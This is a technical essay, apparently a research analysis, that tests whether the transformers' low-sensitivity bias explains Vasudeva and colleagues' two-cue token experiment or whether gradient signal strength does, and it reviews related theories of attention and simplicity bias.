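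On addition modulo 113, this cut the training needed before the model generalised from about 4,500 steps to 3,300, a 27% reduction. The paper's figure of a 36% acceleration describes the same change as an increase in speed. On next-word prediction, the steps needed to reach 70% accuracy fell from 4,000 to 1,000. That test used a tiny model with four layers and a 500-token vocabulary, trained on 1,000 examples, so the result may not carry over to models of ordinary size.

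Haris and colleagues also trained models to compute the parity of two or three hidden bits from inputs of 10 to 100 bits, with some of the training labels wrong. The reward for stability sped up learning by about 35% here too, even though parity is an unstable function. With ρ = 0.5, the parity of three bits has a stability of only 0.125. Without the reward, the model's stability started high and fell as it learned, beginning well before its error on new data dropped. The reward therefore opposed a change the model had to make to solve the task, and Haris and colleagues do not settle why it helped.

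## Which predictor does the attention layer learn, and is sensitivity the reason?

The attention layer learns the decisive-token predictor in the 3–2 setting and the frequent-token predictor in the 12–5 setting. Each time, it learns the less sensitive of the two, and Vasudeva and colleagues conclude that the model has a low-sensitivity bias. A simpler possible explanation is that gradient descent, from its first step, follows the tokens whose counts give the stronger signal about the label. In both settings, those are the tokens that the learned predictor uses.

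### The reported results

In the 3–2 setting, accuracy on the flipped-token test falls to 0, so the trained model follows the decisive tokens on every test input. In the 12–5 setting, accuracy stays high. The output weights are consistent with these results, since their similarity to the decisive pattern is close to 1 in the 3–2 setting, as is their similarity to the frequent pattern in the 12–5 setting.

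The attention weights also shift towards the tokens that the model uses. If attention were perfectly even, the three decisive tokens in a 3–2 input would receive 6% of the weight, the frequent tokens 10% and the irrelevant tokens 84%. After training, the decisive tokens receive the largest share of the three groups, so more than a third. In a 12–5 input, even attention would give the frequent tokens 34% and the irrelevant tokens 64%, but after training the frequent tokens receive more than the irrelevant ones. These shares are group totals, and a 12–5 input has seventeen frequent tokens but only one decisive token, so the frequent group would have the largest total even if the decisive token received several times as much weight as any single frequent token.

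The appendix contains six settings, including the two main ones. In the three with n_s = 3 and n_d = 1, the model uses the decisive tokens. In the other three, with n_s = 1 and n_d = 7, it uses the frequent tokens. Vasudeva and colleagues infer that the model isn't simply biased toward using few tokens, since it could have relied on a single decisive token in the last three settings but did not. They write that it uses the decisive tokens "only when doing so leads to lower sensitivity".

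The results rule out a general preference for few tokens, which would have produced the decisive-token predictor in all six settings. The evidence that sensitivity is the reason is weaker. The six settings vary n_f and m but contain only two combinations of n_s and n_d, so anything else that differs between those two combinations could also explain the results. The researchers also trained no other type of model on these data, so the experiment can't show whether the pattern has anything to do with attention.

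### What the first gradient step favours

The calculation below tests the inference and does not come from any published source. It starts from the fact that attention is almost even at the beginning of training. If it were exactly even, the model's output would depend only on how often each token type occurs:

output = (1/T) × sum over types of (weight of the type × its count)

Here the weight of a type combines the value matrix W_V and the output weights U. Since those matrices begin as small random numbers, the output is close to zero on every input. The usual loss functions then push equally hard on all training examples, upwards if the label is +1 and downwards if it is −1. A type's weight therefore changes in proportion to

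(average count in inputs labelled +1) − (average count in inputs labelled −1)

For the decisive type e1, this difference is n_s, because e1 occurs n_s times with one label and never with the other. For e2 it is −n_s. Let L be the actual vote lead after rounding. The m frequent types that favour the label together have L more tokens than the m that oppose it, so the difference for a frequent type is L/m if it favours +1 and −L/m if it favours −1. For irrelevant types the difference is zero.

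On a flipped input, n_s decisive tokens each push the output towards the wrong label with a weight of n_s, for a total of n_s². The frequent tokens push towards the correct label with a net count of L and a weight of L/m each, for a total of L²/m. The two cues therefore contribute in the ratio

n_s² : L²/m

In the 12–5 setting, for example, e1 gets a weight of 1 and a frequent type gets 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35. A flipped input then scores 12 × 0.35 − 5 × 0.35 − 1 = 1.45, which is positive, so the frequent tokens determine the prediction. In the 3–2 setting, the weights are 3 and 0.0625, and the score is 0.0625 − 9 = −8.9375, so the decisive tokens determine the prediction.

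| Setting (n_s, n_f, n_d, m) | Split | n_s² | L²/m | Stronger signal | Less sensitive | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 1, 6) | 2–1 | 9 | 0.17 | Decisive, 54 to 1 | Decisive | Decisive |
| (3, 5, 1, 16) | 3–2 | 9 | 0.06 | Decisive, 144 to 1 | Decisive | Decisive |
| (3, 7, 1, 28) | 4–3 | 9 | 0.04 | Decisive, 252 to 1 | Decisive | Decisive |
| (1, 7, 7, 10) | 7–0 | 1 | 4.90 | Frequent, 4.9 to 1 | Frequent | Frequent |
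| (1, 17, 7, 20) | 12–5 | 1 | 2.45 | Frequent, 2.45 to 1 | Frequent | Frequent |
| (1, 32, 7, 36) | 19–13 | 1 | 1.00 | Neither | Frequent | Frequent |

Explanations based on signal strength and sensitivity predict the same result in five of the six settings. In those five, a model that counted tokens and took one gradient step, with no preference for low sensitivity, would pass or fail the flipped-token test just as the attention model did.

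The ratio also holds after the first step. The output then has the same size on every training input, so every input contributes equally to the next step, which has the same direction as the first. With even attention and unlimited training data, this would continue throughout training. Real training is noisier because each step uses only 100 inputs and the weight of a type is a product of two random matrices, but the random part matters less as the weights grow.

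Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, prove a closely related result. Their model also has one softmax attention layer, but they train the token embeddings and keep the output vector fixed. After one gradient step, each embedding moves along the output vector in proportion to the token's signed frequency, which is its count in positive inputs minus its count in negative inputs, divided by the total number of tokens. This is again the difference between class averages, apart from a constant factor. The proof also has an error term that shrinks as the embeddings get longer.

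The assumption that attention is nearly even early in training also has support. The query and key weights affect the output only through the attention scores, and changing the scores has little effect while all the values are close to zero. In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024), attention in a one-layer transformer with very small starting weights does not change for about the first ten steps, and begins to shift only later, once the model has learned all the facts in its training data. *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (2025) mathematically analyses a similar sequence, in which the value weights grow first and the query and key weights start to matter later. An earlier study by Snell and colleagues, which *Focus and Dilution* (2026) summarises, also suggests that models learn which words occur together before they adjust their attention to the relevant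 ones.

### The setting where the signals tie

In the setting (1, 32, 7, 36), the intended lead is 7, but rounding reduces it to 6. Its square, 36, equals m, so the two signals are equal. A model with even attention would give scores close to zero on flipped inputs, so small errors in the learned weights would decide each prediction and accuracy would be near 50%. Vasudeva and colleagues nevertheless report that the model uses the frequent tokens here, as the low-sensitivity explanation predicts.

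Attention doesn't stay even, so it could break the tie later in training. To see which way, suppose that each token type has a single attention score, that all the scores start at zero, and that the values are those from the first gradient step: 1 for e1 and 1/6 for a frequent type favouring +1. An input labelled +1 then has an output of 2/50 = 0.04. Raising a token's score moves the output towards that token's value, so the push on the score depends on the difference between the value and the current output, and on how often the token occurs with each label:

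- **e1:** it occurs once in every input labelled +1 and never otherwise, so the average push is ½ × (1 − 0.04) = 0.48.
- **A frequent type favouring +1:** it occurs 19/36 times per input labelled +1, where more attention helps, and 13/36 times per input labelled −1, where more attention hurts. The average push is ½ × [19/36 × (0.167 − 0.04) − 13/36 × (0.167 + 0.04)] = −0.004.

Attention to the decisive token therefore rises, and attention to the frequent tokens falls very slightly. In this simplified model, learning attention would break the tie in favour of the decisive token, contrary to the reported result.

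Other work on attention is consistent with this. Wu and colleagues trained their model on artificial data in which the tokens ranged from almost uninformative to almost decisive, and attention was highest for the most predictive ones. They also prove that if each input contains one decisive token and everything else is irrelevant, the direction of the attention vector, if it settles, must select all the decisive tokens. The theorem doesn't cover data in which frequent tokens compete. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) finds that a model learns a repeated token faster, and that its attention to the relevant position then rises earlier. In the tied setting, each decisive type occurs about 500 times in the training set and each frequent type about 444 times, so repetition gives the frequent types no advantage.

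A weakness of the simplified calculation is that it also predicts a much stronger push towards the decisive token in the 12–5 setting (0.47, compared with 0.03 for a frequent type). The decisive token's score would have to exceed the frequent tokens' scores by about 0.9, the natural logarithm of 2.45, to overturn their advantage of 2.45 to 1 in that setting. The high accuracy on flipped inputs shows that this did not happen. Perhaps the values grew enough to fit the training data before attention shifted much, or perhaps the full layer, in which every token type has its own query, behaves differently from a layer with one score per type.

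How early attention moves also varies between models. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (2025) shows that two gradient steps can be enough for a simple attention model to find the tokens that carry a signal. In *Scan and Snap* (2023), the relative learning rates of different parts of a one-layer transformer affect how concentrated attention becomes and, with Adam, which tokens it selects. Vasudeva and colleagues do not state their learning rate, so a calculation on paper can't reproduce the timing in their runs.

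A second observation suggests an extra push towards the frequent tokens. If attention stayed even in the 12–5 setting, the output weights would have a similarity of 0.84 to the frequent pattern and 0.54 to the decisive one. The reported similarity to the frequent pattern is "close to 1". If that means clearly above 0.84, the trained model relies on the frequent tokens more than we would expect from the counts alone.

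The tied setting is probably the best evidence in the paper for the low-sensitivity explanation, but it is limited. The result appears only as a set of curves and in one sentence that covers all six settings. The tie also depends on the code rounding the same way as the published formula. If the code rounded up, the split would be 20 to 12 and the frequent tokens would have the stronger signal by 1.8 to 1, so this setting, like the other five, would fit both explanations.

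### Blended rules and the size of the sensitivity gap

The published sensitivities are for ideal predictors that use only one kind of token. A trained model can use both kinds, and it can then be much less sensitive than the ideal predictor it resembles.

In the 12–5 setting, a rule can give each decisive token slightly more than seven times the weight of a frequent token. This rule follows the decisive token on flipped inputs, so it scores 0% on the test. But if a replacement removes the decisive token from an ordinary input, the frequent tokens still produce the correct answer. If it adds the other label's decisive token, the two decisive tokens cancel and the frequent tokens again determine the prediction. A single replacement changes the prediction only if it swaps e1 for e2 or e2 for e1. With a vocabulary of 59 types, the probability of this is 1/50 × 1/59, or about 0.0003.

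Similarly, in the 3–2 setting, the frequent tokens determine the prediction on flipped inputs if each has slightly more than three times the weight of a decisive token. On ordinary inputs, the prediction then changes only when an opposing frequent token replaces a favouring one, which happens with a probability of about 0.016.

| Rule | 3–2 setting | 12–5 setting |
|---|---|---|
| Pure decisive-token predictor | 0 | 0.0339 |
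| Pure frequent-token predictor | 0.2878 | 0 |
| Least sensitive blend that follows decisive tokens on flipped inputs | 0 | 0.0003 |
| Least sensitive blend that follows frequent tokens on flipped inputs | 0.016 | 0 |

A preference for low sensitivity among all the rules that fit the data would therefore have only a tiny difference to act on in the 12–5 setting, where the choice is between sensitivities of 0 and 0.0003. It could still explain the results if training compared only the two pure predictors, but gradient descent changes all the weights together and passes through blends of the two.

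The rule that the first gradient step produces is also a blend, and its sensitivity is zero or nearly zero in all six settings. In the 12–5 setting, its output on an ordinary input is proportional to 3.45, and the most damaging single replacement lowers this by 2. A model that followed only signal strength would therefore also be insensitive. Low sensitivity could be a by-product of combining the evidence. If so, measuring it in the trained models would not show why they learned their rules.

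### Settings that would separate the explanations

The two explanations depend on different properties of the data. For the sensitivity of the frequent-token predictor, a lead of 3 is as good as a lead of 7, because neither can disappear after one replacement. The strength of the signal, however, grows with the square of the lead and shrinks as the number of frequent types rises. It is therefore easy to find settings in which the predictions differ:

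| Setting (n_s, n_f, n_d, m) | Split | Less sensitive pure predictor | First-step signal, decisive to frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 17, 3, 20) | 10–7 | Frequent | 2.2 to 1 |
| (1, 17, 7, 80) | 12–5 | Frequent | 1.6 to 1 |
| (3, 17, 7, 20) | 12–5 | Neither, both are 0 | 3.7 to 1 |
| (3, 17, 15, 20) | 16–1 | Neither, both are 0 | 0.8 to 1 |

The setting (1, 17, 3, 20) is the 12–5 setting with a smaller lead. The frequent-token predictor still has a sensitivity of 0, but its signal falls from 2.45 to 0.45, while the decisive token's signal stays at 1. High accuracy on flipped inputs would support the low-sensitivity explanation, and accuracy near 0% would support the signal-strength explanation.

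The setting (1, 17, 7, 80) keeps the 12–5 split and spreads the frequent tokens over four times as many types. If only sensitivity matters, the model should keep using the frequent tokens however large m becomes. If signal strength matters, it should switch to the decisive token around m = 49.

With n_s = 3 and n_d = 7, both pure predictors have a sensitivity of 0, so the low-sensitivity explanation predicts no preference. The signal-strength explanation predicts that the model will rely on the decisive tokens, and that it will switch to the frequent ones if n_d rises to 15. Such a switch would show that signal strength can determine which predictor the model learns even when both pure predictors are equally sensitive.

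The opposite conflict, in which sensitivity favours the decisive tokens and the signal favours the frequent ones, can't arise with three decisive tokens. The frequent-token predictor is sensitive only if its lead is 1 or 2, and its signal is then at most 4/m, far below 9. The researchers therefore could not have distinguished the explanations using the three settings with n_s = 3 and n_d = 1, whatever values they chose for n_f and m.

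These predictions are for plain gradient descent, which Vasudeva and colleagues used. Adam rescales the steps so that all weights initially change by about the same amount. A model trained with Adam would start close to the rule that counts every informative token equally, and in the setting (1, 17, 3, 20) that rule favours the frequent tokens by 3 to 1. Both explanations would then predict the same result, so repeating the experiment with Adam would not distinguish between them.

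The flipped-token test isn't quite enough by itself because of the blends. In the setting (1, 17, 3, 20), the first-step rule follows the decisive token on flipped inputs, yet its sensitivity is only about 0.0003. An accuracy of 0% on flipped inputs would therefore rule out a preference for the less sensitive pure predictor, but not a preference for insensitive rules in general. For a fuller test, researchers would also publish each trained model's sensitivity and the weights it gives to the two kinds of token.

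The paper comes close to running the first of these tests. Its illustration of the data shows an input with n_s = 1 and n_d = 3, and the caption correctly states that the frequent-token predictor is the less sensitive one. But all the runs with n_s = 1 use n_d = 7. *Simplicity Bias of Transformers to Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* (Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the paper, has the same illustration and the same six settings. The illustrated input would not have separated the explanations either, because with only seven frequent types per label the ratio is 9/7, or about 1.3 to 1 in favour of the frequent tokens. A lead of 3 with the twenty types of the 12–5 setting would have separated them.

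### Repeat runs and later work

The two-cue experiment appears to have no published replication or extension to settings like these. Later research on the low-sensitivity bias has mostly returned to bit strings. Kövér and colleagues study which Boolean functions transformers can represent and learn, and *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) examines the effect of noisy input bits. Neither sets a decisive token against a majority of weak ones.

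A replication would need many random starts, because one-layer attention models can learn different rules from the same kind of data. Vasudeva and colleagues don't state how many starts they used. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) trained 30 copies of a one-layer, single-head model in each of several settings, on a task where attending to the largest number in the input is a shortcut. In one setting, 10 of the 30 copies learned a rule that generalised. In another, 2 did, and they gave the largest number about 31% of their attention on average, compared with 93% for the other 28. In a third setting, none did.

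Random variation of this kind is unlikely to change the outcome in the 3–2 setting, where the decisive tokens have a signal 144 times as strong. It matters most in the tied setting, where a model guided by signal strength alone could favor either kind of token, so a single run that favored the frequent ones would be weak evidence. If 30 runs all favored them, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation. The model is so small that 30 runs would take very little compute.

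## Why would transformers favour insensitive functions?

Earlier research also supports the low-sensitivity explanation. It found that transformers working on bit strings tend to favour functions whose output rarely changes when one bit flips. Three lines of theory try to explain this tendency, using the speed at which training fits different parts of a function, the shape of the error around a trained model, and the share of possible weight settings that compute each function. Their main test case is parity, the most sensitive function, so it is unclear whether they apply to a choice between a decisive token and a majority of weak ones.

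### Transformers and LSTMs on bit strings

Much of the evidence comes from *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, in which Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues compare transformers with LSTMs. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a running summary.

The researchers began with untrained models, mostly on strings of 20 bits. A random Boolean function has a sensitivity of about 0.5 when divided by the string's length. When they drew all the weights uniformly between −10 and 10, the transformers were heavily concentrated at very low sensitivities, and the LSTMs much less so. With a standard scheme for setting initial weights, both had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was somewhat lower.

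The contrast is clearest for parity, one of about 4.3 billion Boolean functions of five bits. Among 10 million random LSTMs, about 1 in 30,000 computed it, while none of 10 million random transformers did.

The two types of model also differed after training. The researchers gave both types 1,000 random strings of 40 bits with random labels and trained them until they made no errors. An enormous number of functions fit such a dataset, so which one a model learns depends on its own tendencies. Sensitivity rose during training in both types, but it ended much lower in the transformers.

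Their other main experiments used sparse functions, which depend on only a few bits of a long string. Parity over 4 hidden bits out of 40 has a sensitivity of 0.1, compared with 1 for parity over all 40. With 30,000 training examples, transformers learned the sparse version and generalised well, while LSTMs reached 100% accuracy on the training data but stayed near 50% on new strings. On parity over all 40 bits, however, LSTMs learned the function easily and transformers struggled to fit even the training data.

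Bhattamishra and colleagues then flipped some of the training labels at random. With 5% to 20% of the labels wrong, transformers still reached perfect accuracy on clean data for the sparse parity. Their training accuracy settled at the share of correct labels, so they had ignored the errors instead of memorising them, though some started to memorise after much longer training. With 10% to 30% of the labels wrong, transformers were also almost perfect when the label was the majority of 5 hidden bits in a string of 50 to 200, or depended on a single bit in a string of 100 to 700. LSTMs fitted the training data completely but fell below 75% accuracy on the longer strings.

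These experiments show that transformers can learn both a one-bit rule and a small majority, but not which one they would favour, because each dataset has only one correct rule. Bhattamishra and colleagues also caution that the low-sensitivity bias does not directly explain the success on sparse functions. When they varied string length, the two types of network performed about equally well.

The type of noise also matters. *Trapped by simplicity* studies errors in the input bits, with labels computed from the clean bits. The best predictor for the noisy inputs is then often less sensitive than the true function. When it is, a model biased towards low sensitivity will typically miss the true function, even if the data is in principle enough to identify it.

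### The speed of learning each term

The spectral explanation uses the same weighted sums of products of bits as the case for noise stability. For the majority of three bits, the sum is

majority = ½ (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)

It has three terms of degree 1 and one of degree 3. Average sensitivity is the average degree of the terms, weighted by their squared coefficients, so a network that learns low-degree terms first will represent less sensitive functions before more sensitive ones.

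In *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, Yang and Salman (2019) analyse this for fully connected networks in the limit of infinite width. In that limit, the weights barely move during training, and the output changes linearly with them. The kernel, K(x, y), then describes how strongly a training step on string y changes the output on string x. For strings of a given length, the kernel of these networks depends only on how many positions hold the same bit in both strings.

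This symmetry makes the products of bits independent of one another during training. If the inputs are uniformly random strings and the loss is the squared error, the share of a term's initial error that remains after t steps is

(1 − 2αμ)^t

where α is the learning rate and μ is the term's eigenvalue, which is the same for all products of the same degree. A larger eigenvalue means faster learning. Suppose, for example, that 2αμ is 0.2 for degree 1 and 0.02 for degree 3. After ten steps, 11% of the error remains in the single-bit terms and 82% in the three-bit product. The network has then learned something close to ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃), and the sign of that sum is already the majority.

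Yang and Salman prove that the eigenvalues never increase with degree, but only when even and odd degrees are considered separately:

μ₀ ≥ μ₂ ≥ μ₄ ≥ … and μ₁ ≥ μ₃ ≥ μ₅ ≥ …

Vasudeva and colleagues state the same result for transformers. The result is weak because it does not compare even degrees with odd ones, so degree 2 could be learned more slowly than degree 3. It also allows ties. Yang and Salman describe a 32-layer network with large weights in which the odd-degree eigenvalues are all equal and the even-degree ones are zero, so it does not favour any odd function over another.

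The transformer version of the result replaces softmax with linear attention, which uses the scores directly as weights, and assumes infinitely many attention heads. Vasudeva and colleagues acknowledge that other architectures have a similar weak bias, so the result can't explain why transformers would be less sensitive than LSTMs or fully connected networks.

There also seems to be a gap in the proof. It relies on the kernel depending only on the number of matching bits, but the attention formula used in the proof also compares tokens at different positions. For example, an input of two tokens with two bits each matches itself in all four bits, so the kernel between the input and itself should have the same value whatever the tokens are. But the formula gives a value twice as large for the tokens (+1, +1) and (+1, +1) as for (+1, +1) and (+1, −1), because the two tokens in the first input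 also match each other. The proof would work if a fully connected layer mixed the whole input before the attention layer, but ordinary transformers have no such layer.

### Why parity needs finely tuned weights

Hahn and Rofin (2024) show in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that a transformer with softmax attention and finite width needs finely tuned weights to compute a very sensitive function on long inputs.

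If attention is spread evenly over 100 bits, each bit contributes 1% of the average, so flipping one bit moves the average very little. But parity switches between +1 and −1 with every flip. The network therefore has to amplify tiny differences, which it can do with large weights or with layer norm, a standard step that divides each vector by the standard deviation of its entries. If the entries are almost equal, the divisor is close to zero and small differences become large.

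Hahn and Rofin put a lower limit on this amplification. Let S be the function's average sensitivity on strings of n bits. Apart from a small correction, they prove that

C × average of (amplification²) ≥ S / √(n log n)

where C depends on the size of the weights. For parity, S equals n, so the right-hand side grows almost as fast as √n. For a majority, S is only of order √n, so the limit doesn't grow with length.

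Strong amplification by layer norm is fragile because it requires a vector's entries to be almost exactly equal. A small random change in the weights makes them less equal and reduces the amplification, so the output no longer responds to single bits. Hahn and Rofin measure this fragility by sharpness, the average squared change in the output when a small random vector is added to the weights. If the outputs are +1 and −1, the sharpness on very long inputs is at least S/n, minus a term that shrinks exponentially as the dimension of the token vectors grows.

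For parity this limit is close to 1, however small the change in the weights. A model that always returned 0 would also have a mean squared error of 1, so the altered model is no better than one that ignores its input. In this sense, transformers that compute parity are isolated points in weight space, because almost all nearby weight settings compute something else, usually a much less sensitive function. This applies only to long inputs, since at any fixed length a small enough change does no harm.

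Hahn and Rofin tested this by training transformers on parity, majority, the first bit and the mean of the bits, with inputs of 4 to 30 bits. Sharpness increased steadily with input length for parity, but was orders of magnitude lower and hardly increased for the other three functions. In runs on 25-bit parity, error fell suddenly and sharpness rose steeply at the same time.

Another experiment bears more directly on which function a model chooses. Hahn and Rofin drew random functions of 10 bits and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. Measured on all 1,024 strings, the functions the transformers learned were less sensitive than the originals. They then trained new transformers on the full set of answers from either the original or the learned function, and those fitting the learned functions had lower sharpness. The less sensitive functions are therefore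 easier to represent robustly, as the theory predicts.

The theory also explains why intermediate steps help. If a transformer writes down the running parity after each bit, every step combines only the previous result with one new bit. With this approach, sharpness stayed low even for inputs of about 300 bits.

The theorems cover functions with a single output, computed by transformer encoders, in which every position can attend to every other. They describe where the solutions lie in parameter space, but Hahn and Rofin note that the theorems don't prove how gradient descent will move towards those solutions.

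### How many weight settings compute a function

Kövér and colleagues ask how much of the space of possible weights each function occupies. They draw all the weights at random from a bounded region and consider the strings on which no single flip changes the output, which have a sensitivity of 0. With probability 1, once the length N is large enough, a random transformer has at least

N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

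such strings, where D is the length of the token vectors and L is the number of layers. The argument again concerns layer norm. For any given string, only a small share of the weight settings make the divisor small enough to amplify single flips.

Functions with fewer such strings occupy zero share of the weight space, so random weights will almost surely miss them. Parity is one example, because every flip changes its output. Another is FIRST, which returns the first bit. Only flipping that bit changes the output, so every string has a sensitivity of exactly 1. A majority function, by contrast, has a huge number of strings with a clear winner. Kövér and colleagues conjecture that majority functions occupy a positive share of the weight space.

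The researchers point out that the result for FIRST conflicts with practice, since their transformers learn FIRST reliably at moderate lengths. They attribute the difference to the theorem applying only to sufficiently long inputs. For a model with the dimensions of LLaMa 7B (vectors of 4,096 numbers and 32 layers), the formula gives about N^59. This exceeds the total number of strings of length N until N reaches about 535, so the guarantee can't apply to shorter inputs.

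These results assume that layer norm can divide by a number arbitrarily close to zero. Software normally adds a small constant to prevent this. Kövér and colleagues show that if this constant is included and outputs must stay a fixed distance from the decision boundary, a transformer fails on every non-constant function, including majority as well as parity, once the inputs are long enough.

The theorem is about random weights, but trained models matter more here. If training worked like drawing random weights until a set fitted the data, it would find functions that occupy more of the weight space more often. Bhattamishra and colleagues cite evidence that ordinary training often comes close to this. Kövér and colleagues find that sensitivities stay low after training, but they don't claim that training is equivalent to random sampling. A direct test for competing cues would be to draw random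 weights, keep the models that fit the training set and count how many follow each cue. Neither paper reports such a count.

### Do these results rank the two predictors?

All three explanations are most informative about parity. The two predictors in the artificial data are much less sensitive, with a highest published value of 0.4502 across the six settings, compared with 1 for parity. Their closest equivalents on bit strings are a one-bit rule and a majority rule. The table compares these with parity on strings of 101 bits, except in the last two rows, which are for very long strings.

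| | One-bit rule | Majority | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sensitivity | 1 | about 8 | 101 |
| Divided by the length | 0.01 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Share of strings with sensitivity 0 | 0% | 84% | 0% |
| Lower limit on sharpness (Hahn and Rofin) | 0 | 0 | close to 1 |
| Ruled out by the count of insensitive strings (Kövér and colleagues) | Yes | No | Yes |

The sharpness theorem doesn't separate the one-bit rule from the majority, because its limit is zero whenever average sensitivity grows more slowly than length. Of the other two measures, average sensitivity is lower for the one-bit rule, but the number of insensitive strings is higher for the majority. The claim that transformers prefer insensitive functions could therefore predict either one, depending on the measure.

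Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, use seven theories of transformers to predict which tasks are easy and which are hard. Under the sensitivity theory, both majority and sparse functions count as easy. In their experiments across all seven theories, predictions that a task is hard were much more accurate than predictions that it is easy. Even if the "easy" predictions were reliable, we could not use them to tell which of two easy rules a model learns when both fit the data.

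The spectral result doesn't show which cue a transformer would favour either. In the artificial data, each predictor is the sign of a weighted count of tokens, so the simplest terms are enough for both. Under the theorem, terms of the same degree are learned at the same speed. The theorem also assumes uniformly random strings, whereas some tokens in this data occur far more often with one label than with the other. It therefore leaves out the differences that determine the signal strength in the first gradient step.

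Hahn and Rofin's result is also difficult to apply to the two-cue model because their sensitivity measure tracks how far the output moves, while the model predicts with only the output's sign. By their measure, the mean of n bits has an average sensitivity of 1/n, yet the sign of that mean gives the majority. A model can therefore output the mean, without amplifying it, and still classify every input correctly. The two-cue model also lacks layer norm, which is what causes the fragility in their proof.

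The theory's most relevant result for the experiment concerns individual strings. When a string is almost tied, the majority function's sensitivity on it is proportional to its length n, and a transformer with outputs of +1 and −1 needs amplification of order n^(1/4). Every input in the 3–2 setting is almost tied in its frequent tokens. A similar argument might count against the frequent-token predictor in that setting if the model had layer norm, the inputs were much longer, and the outputs were fixed at +1 and −1. At 50 tokens, however, n^(1/4) is only about 2.7, and the unknown constant in the bound could easily matter more.

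One explanation for the bias would favour decisive tokens in general. Bhattamishra and colleagues observed that their random transformers behaved as if each attention head selected a single token. Transformers restricted to such "hard" attention can compute only functions of low average sensitivity, and they can't compute majorities on inputs of every length. This explanation fits models with large random weights. The two-cue model starts with small weights and almost even attention, which is nearly the opposite of hard attention, and it learned the majority in the 12–5 setting.

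The predictors do differ in the size of their weights. Suppose attention is even and the output must reach +1 or −1. In the 3–2 setting, the decisive-token predictor needs weights of 50/3 on two types, so the sum of their squares is 556. The frequent-token predictor needs weights of 50 on 32 types, for a sum of 80,000. In the 12–5 setting, the sums are 5,000 for the decisive-token predictor and 2,041 for the frequent-token predictor. The larger sum is 144 times the smaller in the first setting and 2.45 times in the second, and these ratios equal the ratios of signal strength.

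Vasudeva and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that, when the classes are separable, gradient descent on a linear classifier tends towards the max-margin solution, the rule with the smallest weights for a given distance from the decision boundary. Here that rule blends the two predictors in the same proportions as the rule from the first gradient step. A preference for small weights would therefore predict reliance on the same cue as signal strength does whenever attention stays even, including where sensitivity predicts reliance on the other cue or no preference.

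## Does softmax attention favour a few tokens instead?

The comparisons of signal strength and weight size both assume that attention stays evenly spread across tokens. When training also changes the attention weights, a single softmax head tends to concentrate on a few tokens, sometimes on just one. In the 12–5 setting, this would favour the decisive-token predictor, which is the more sensitive of the two predictors.

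### The feedback between attention and values

Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, study a very small model with this tendency. It has one attention score and one value for each token, and training can change all of them freely. Let s be a token's attention weight and u the amount by which its value pushes the output towards the correct label. The model's output is then the average of the u's, weighted by attention. With the logistic loss, the usual loss for two-label classifiers, very small gradient steps change the two quantities at these rates:

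change in u = γ × s

change in the token's score = γ × s × (u − output)

Here γ is the probability that the model still gives to the wrong label, so learning slows down as the model becomes confident.

According to the first equation, a token's value grows faster the more attention it receives. According to the second, its score rises if its value is above the weighted average and falls if below. A token that starts slightly ahead therefore gains attention, its value grows faster, and the larger value raises its score again. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) compares this loop to expectation–maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between assigning data points to groups and updating the groups to fit their members.

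Varre and colleagues prove that the gaps between the values keep widening and that the attention weight of the token with the highest starting value approaches 1. That token doesn't need to be more informative than the others, since a random difference in the starting weights is enough.

However, the process is slow. The table shows the solution of the two equations for an input of two tokens that start with equal attention and with values of 0.2 and 0.1.

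| Probability given to the correct label | Attention to the first token | Attention to the second token |
|---|---|---|
| 54% (start) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 97% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 99.6% | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Most of the concentration happens after the model classifies the input correctly. With a smaller starting difference, it would happen even later. If training stops soon after the model fits its data, attention may have hardly changed.

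The loss function also affects how much attention concentrates. With squared error, the gradient shrinks exponentially as the model approaches its target, so the gradients on the scores add up to a finite total and attention concentrates only partly. With logistic loss, the gradient shrinks so slowly that this total grows without limit.

The concentration depends on the attention weights having a fixed total, so that raising one token's weight lowers the others. Sigmoid attention instead gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 regardless of the others. Varre and colleagues found no comparable concentration when they replaced softmax with a sigmoid or with ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero. Squaring the scores and dividing by the sum of the squares can also drive attention to a single token, so the exponential in softmax isn't essential. Varre and colleagues also compared two language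 models with 7 billion parameters, which other researchers had trained under matched conditions, one with softmax attention and one with sigmoid. The softmax heads gave a clearly larger share of their attention to their top token.

The theory leaves out an important feature of the two-cue experiment, which is that token types recur across many inputs. It considers scores and values for one fixed set of tokens with one target, but in a real layer they depend on these recurring types. A frequent token such as "warm" helps on some reviews and hurts on others, so its value reflects its average usefulness.

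### A test in which any token would do

Varre and colleagues also trained small transformers on a task that doesn't require concentrated attention. They divided a vocabulary into four equal groups, one for each label, and filled each input with 11 random tokens from a single group. Every token is decisive, so a model can predict the right label however it distributes its attention.

To test how much the trained model depends on a single token, they took two inputs with different labels and swapped their most-attended tokens. They then checked whether each prediction switched to the other input's label. Each altered input still contained ten tokens for its original label and only one for the other.

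They report that the predictions of a softmax model with one layer and one head were "easily reversed". The effect gradually disappeared as they added heads and layers, because different heads concentrated on different tokens. They give the success rates only in charts, which for models with several heads or layers show the rate for whichever head was easiest to exploit.

The one-head result does not fit the low-sensitivity explanation well. A model that counts all 11 tokens equally has a vote lead of 11, so its sensitivity is 0. Another model could rank all token types and follow the highest-ranked one in the input. Replacing a random token with another from the whole vocabulary would then change the prediction if the new token belonged to another label and outranked all the others. If the ranking is unrelated to the labels, this happens with a probability of roughly 0.1. Training produced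 something closer to this more sensitive rule, even though the equally accurate counting rule was available.

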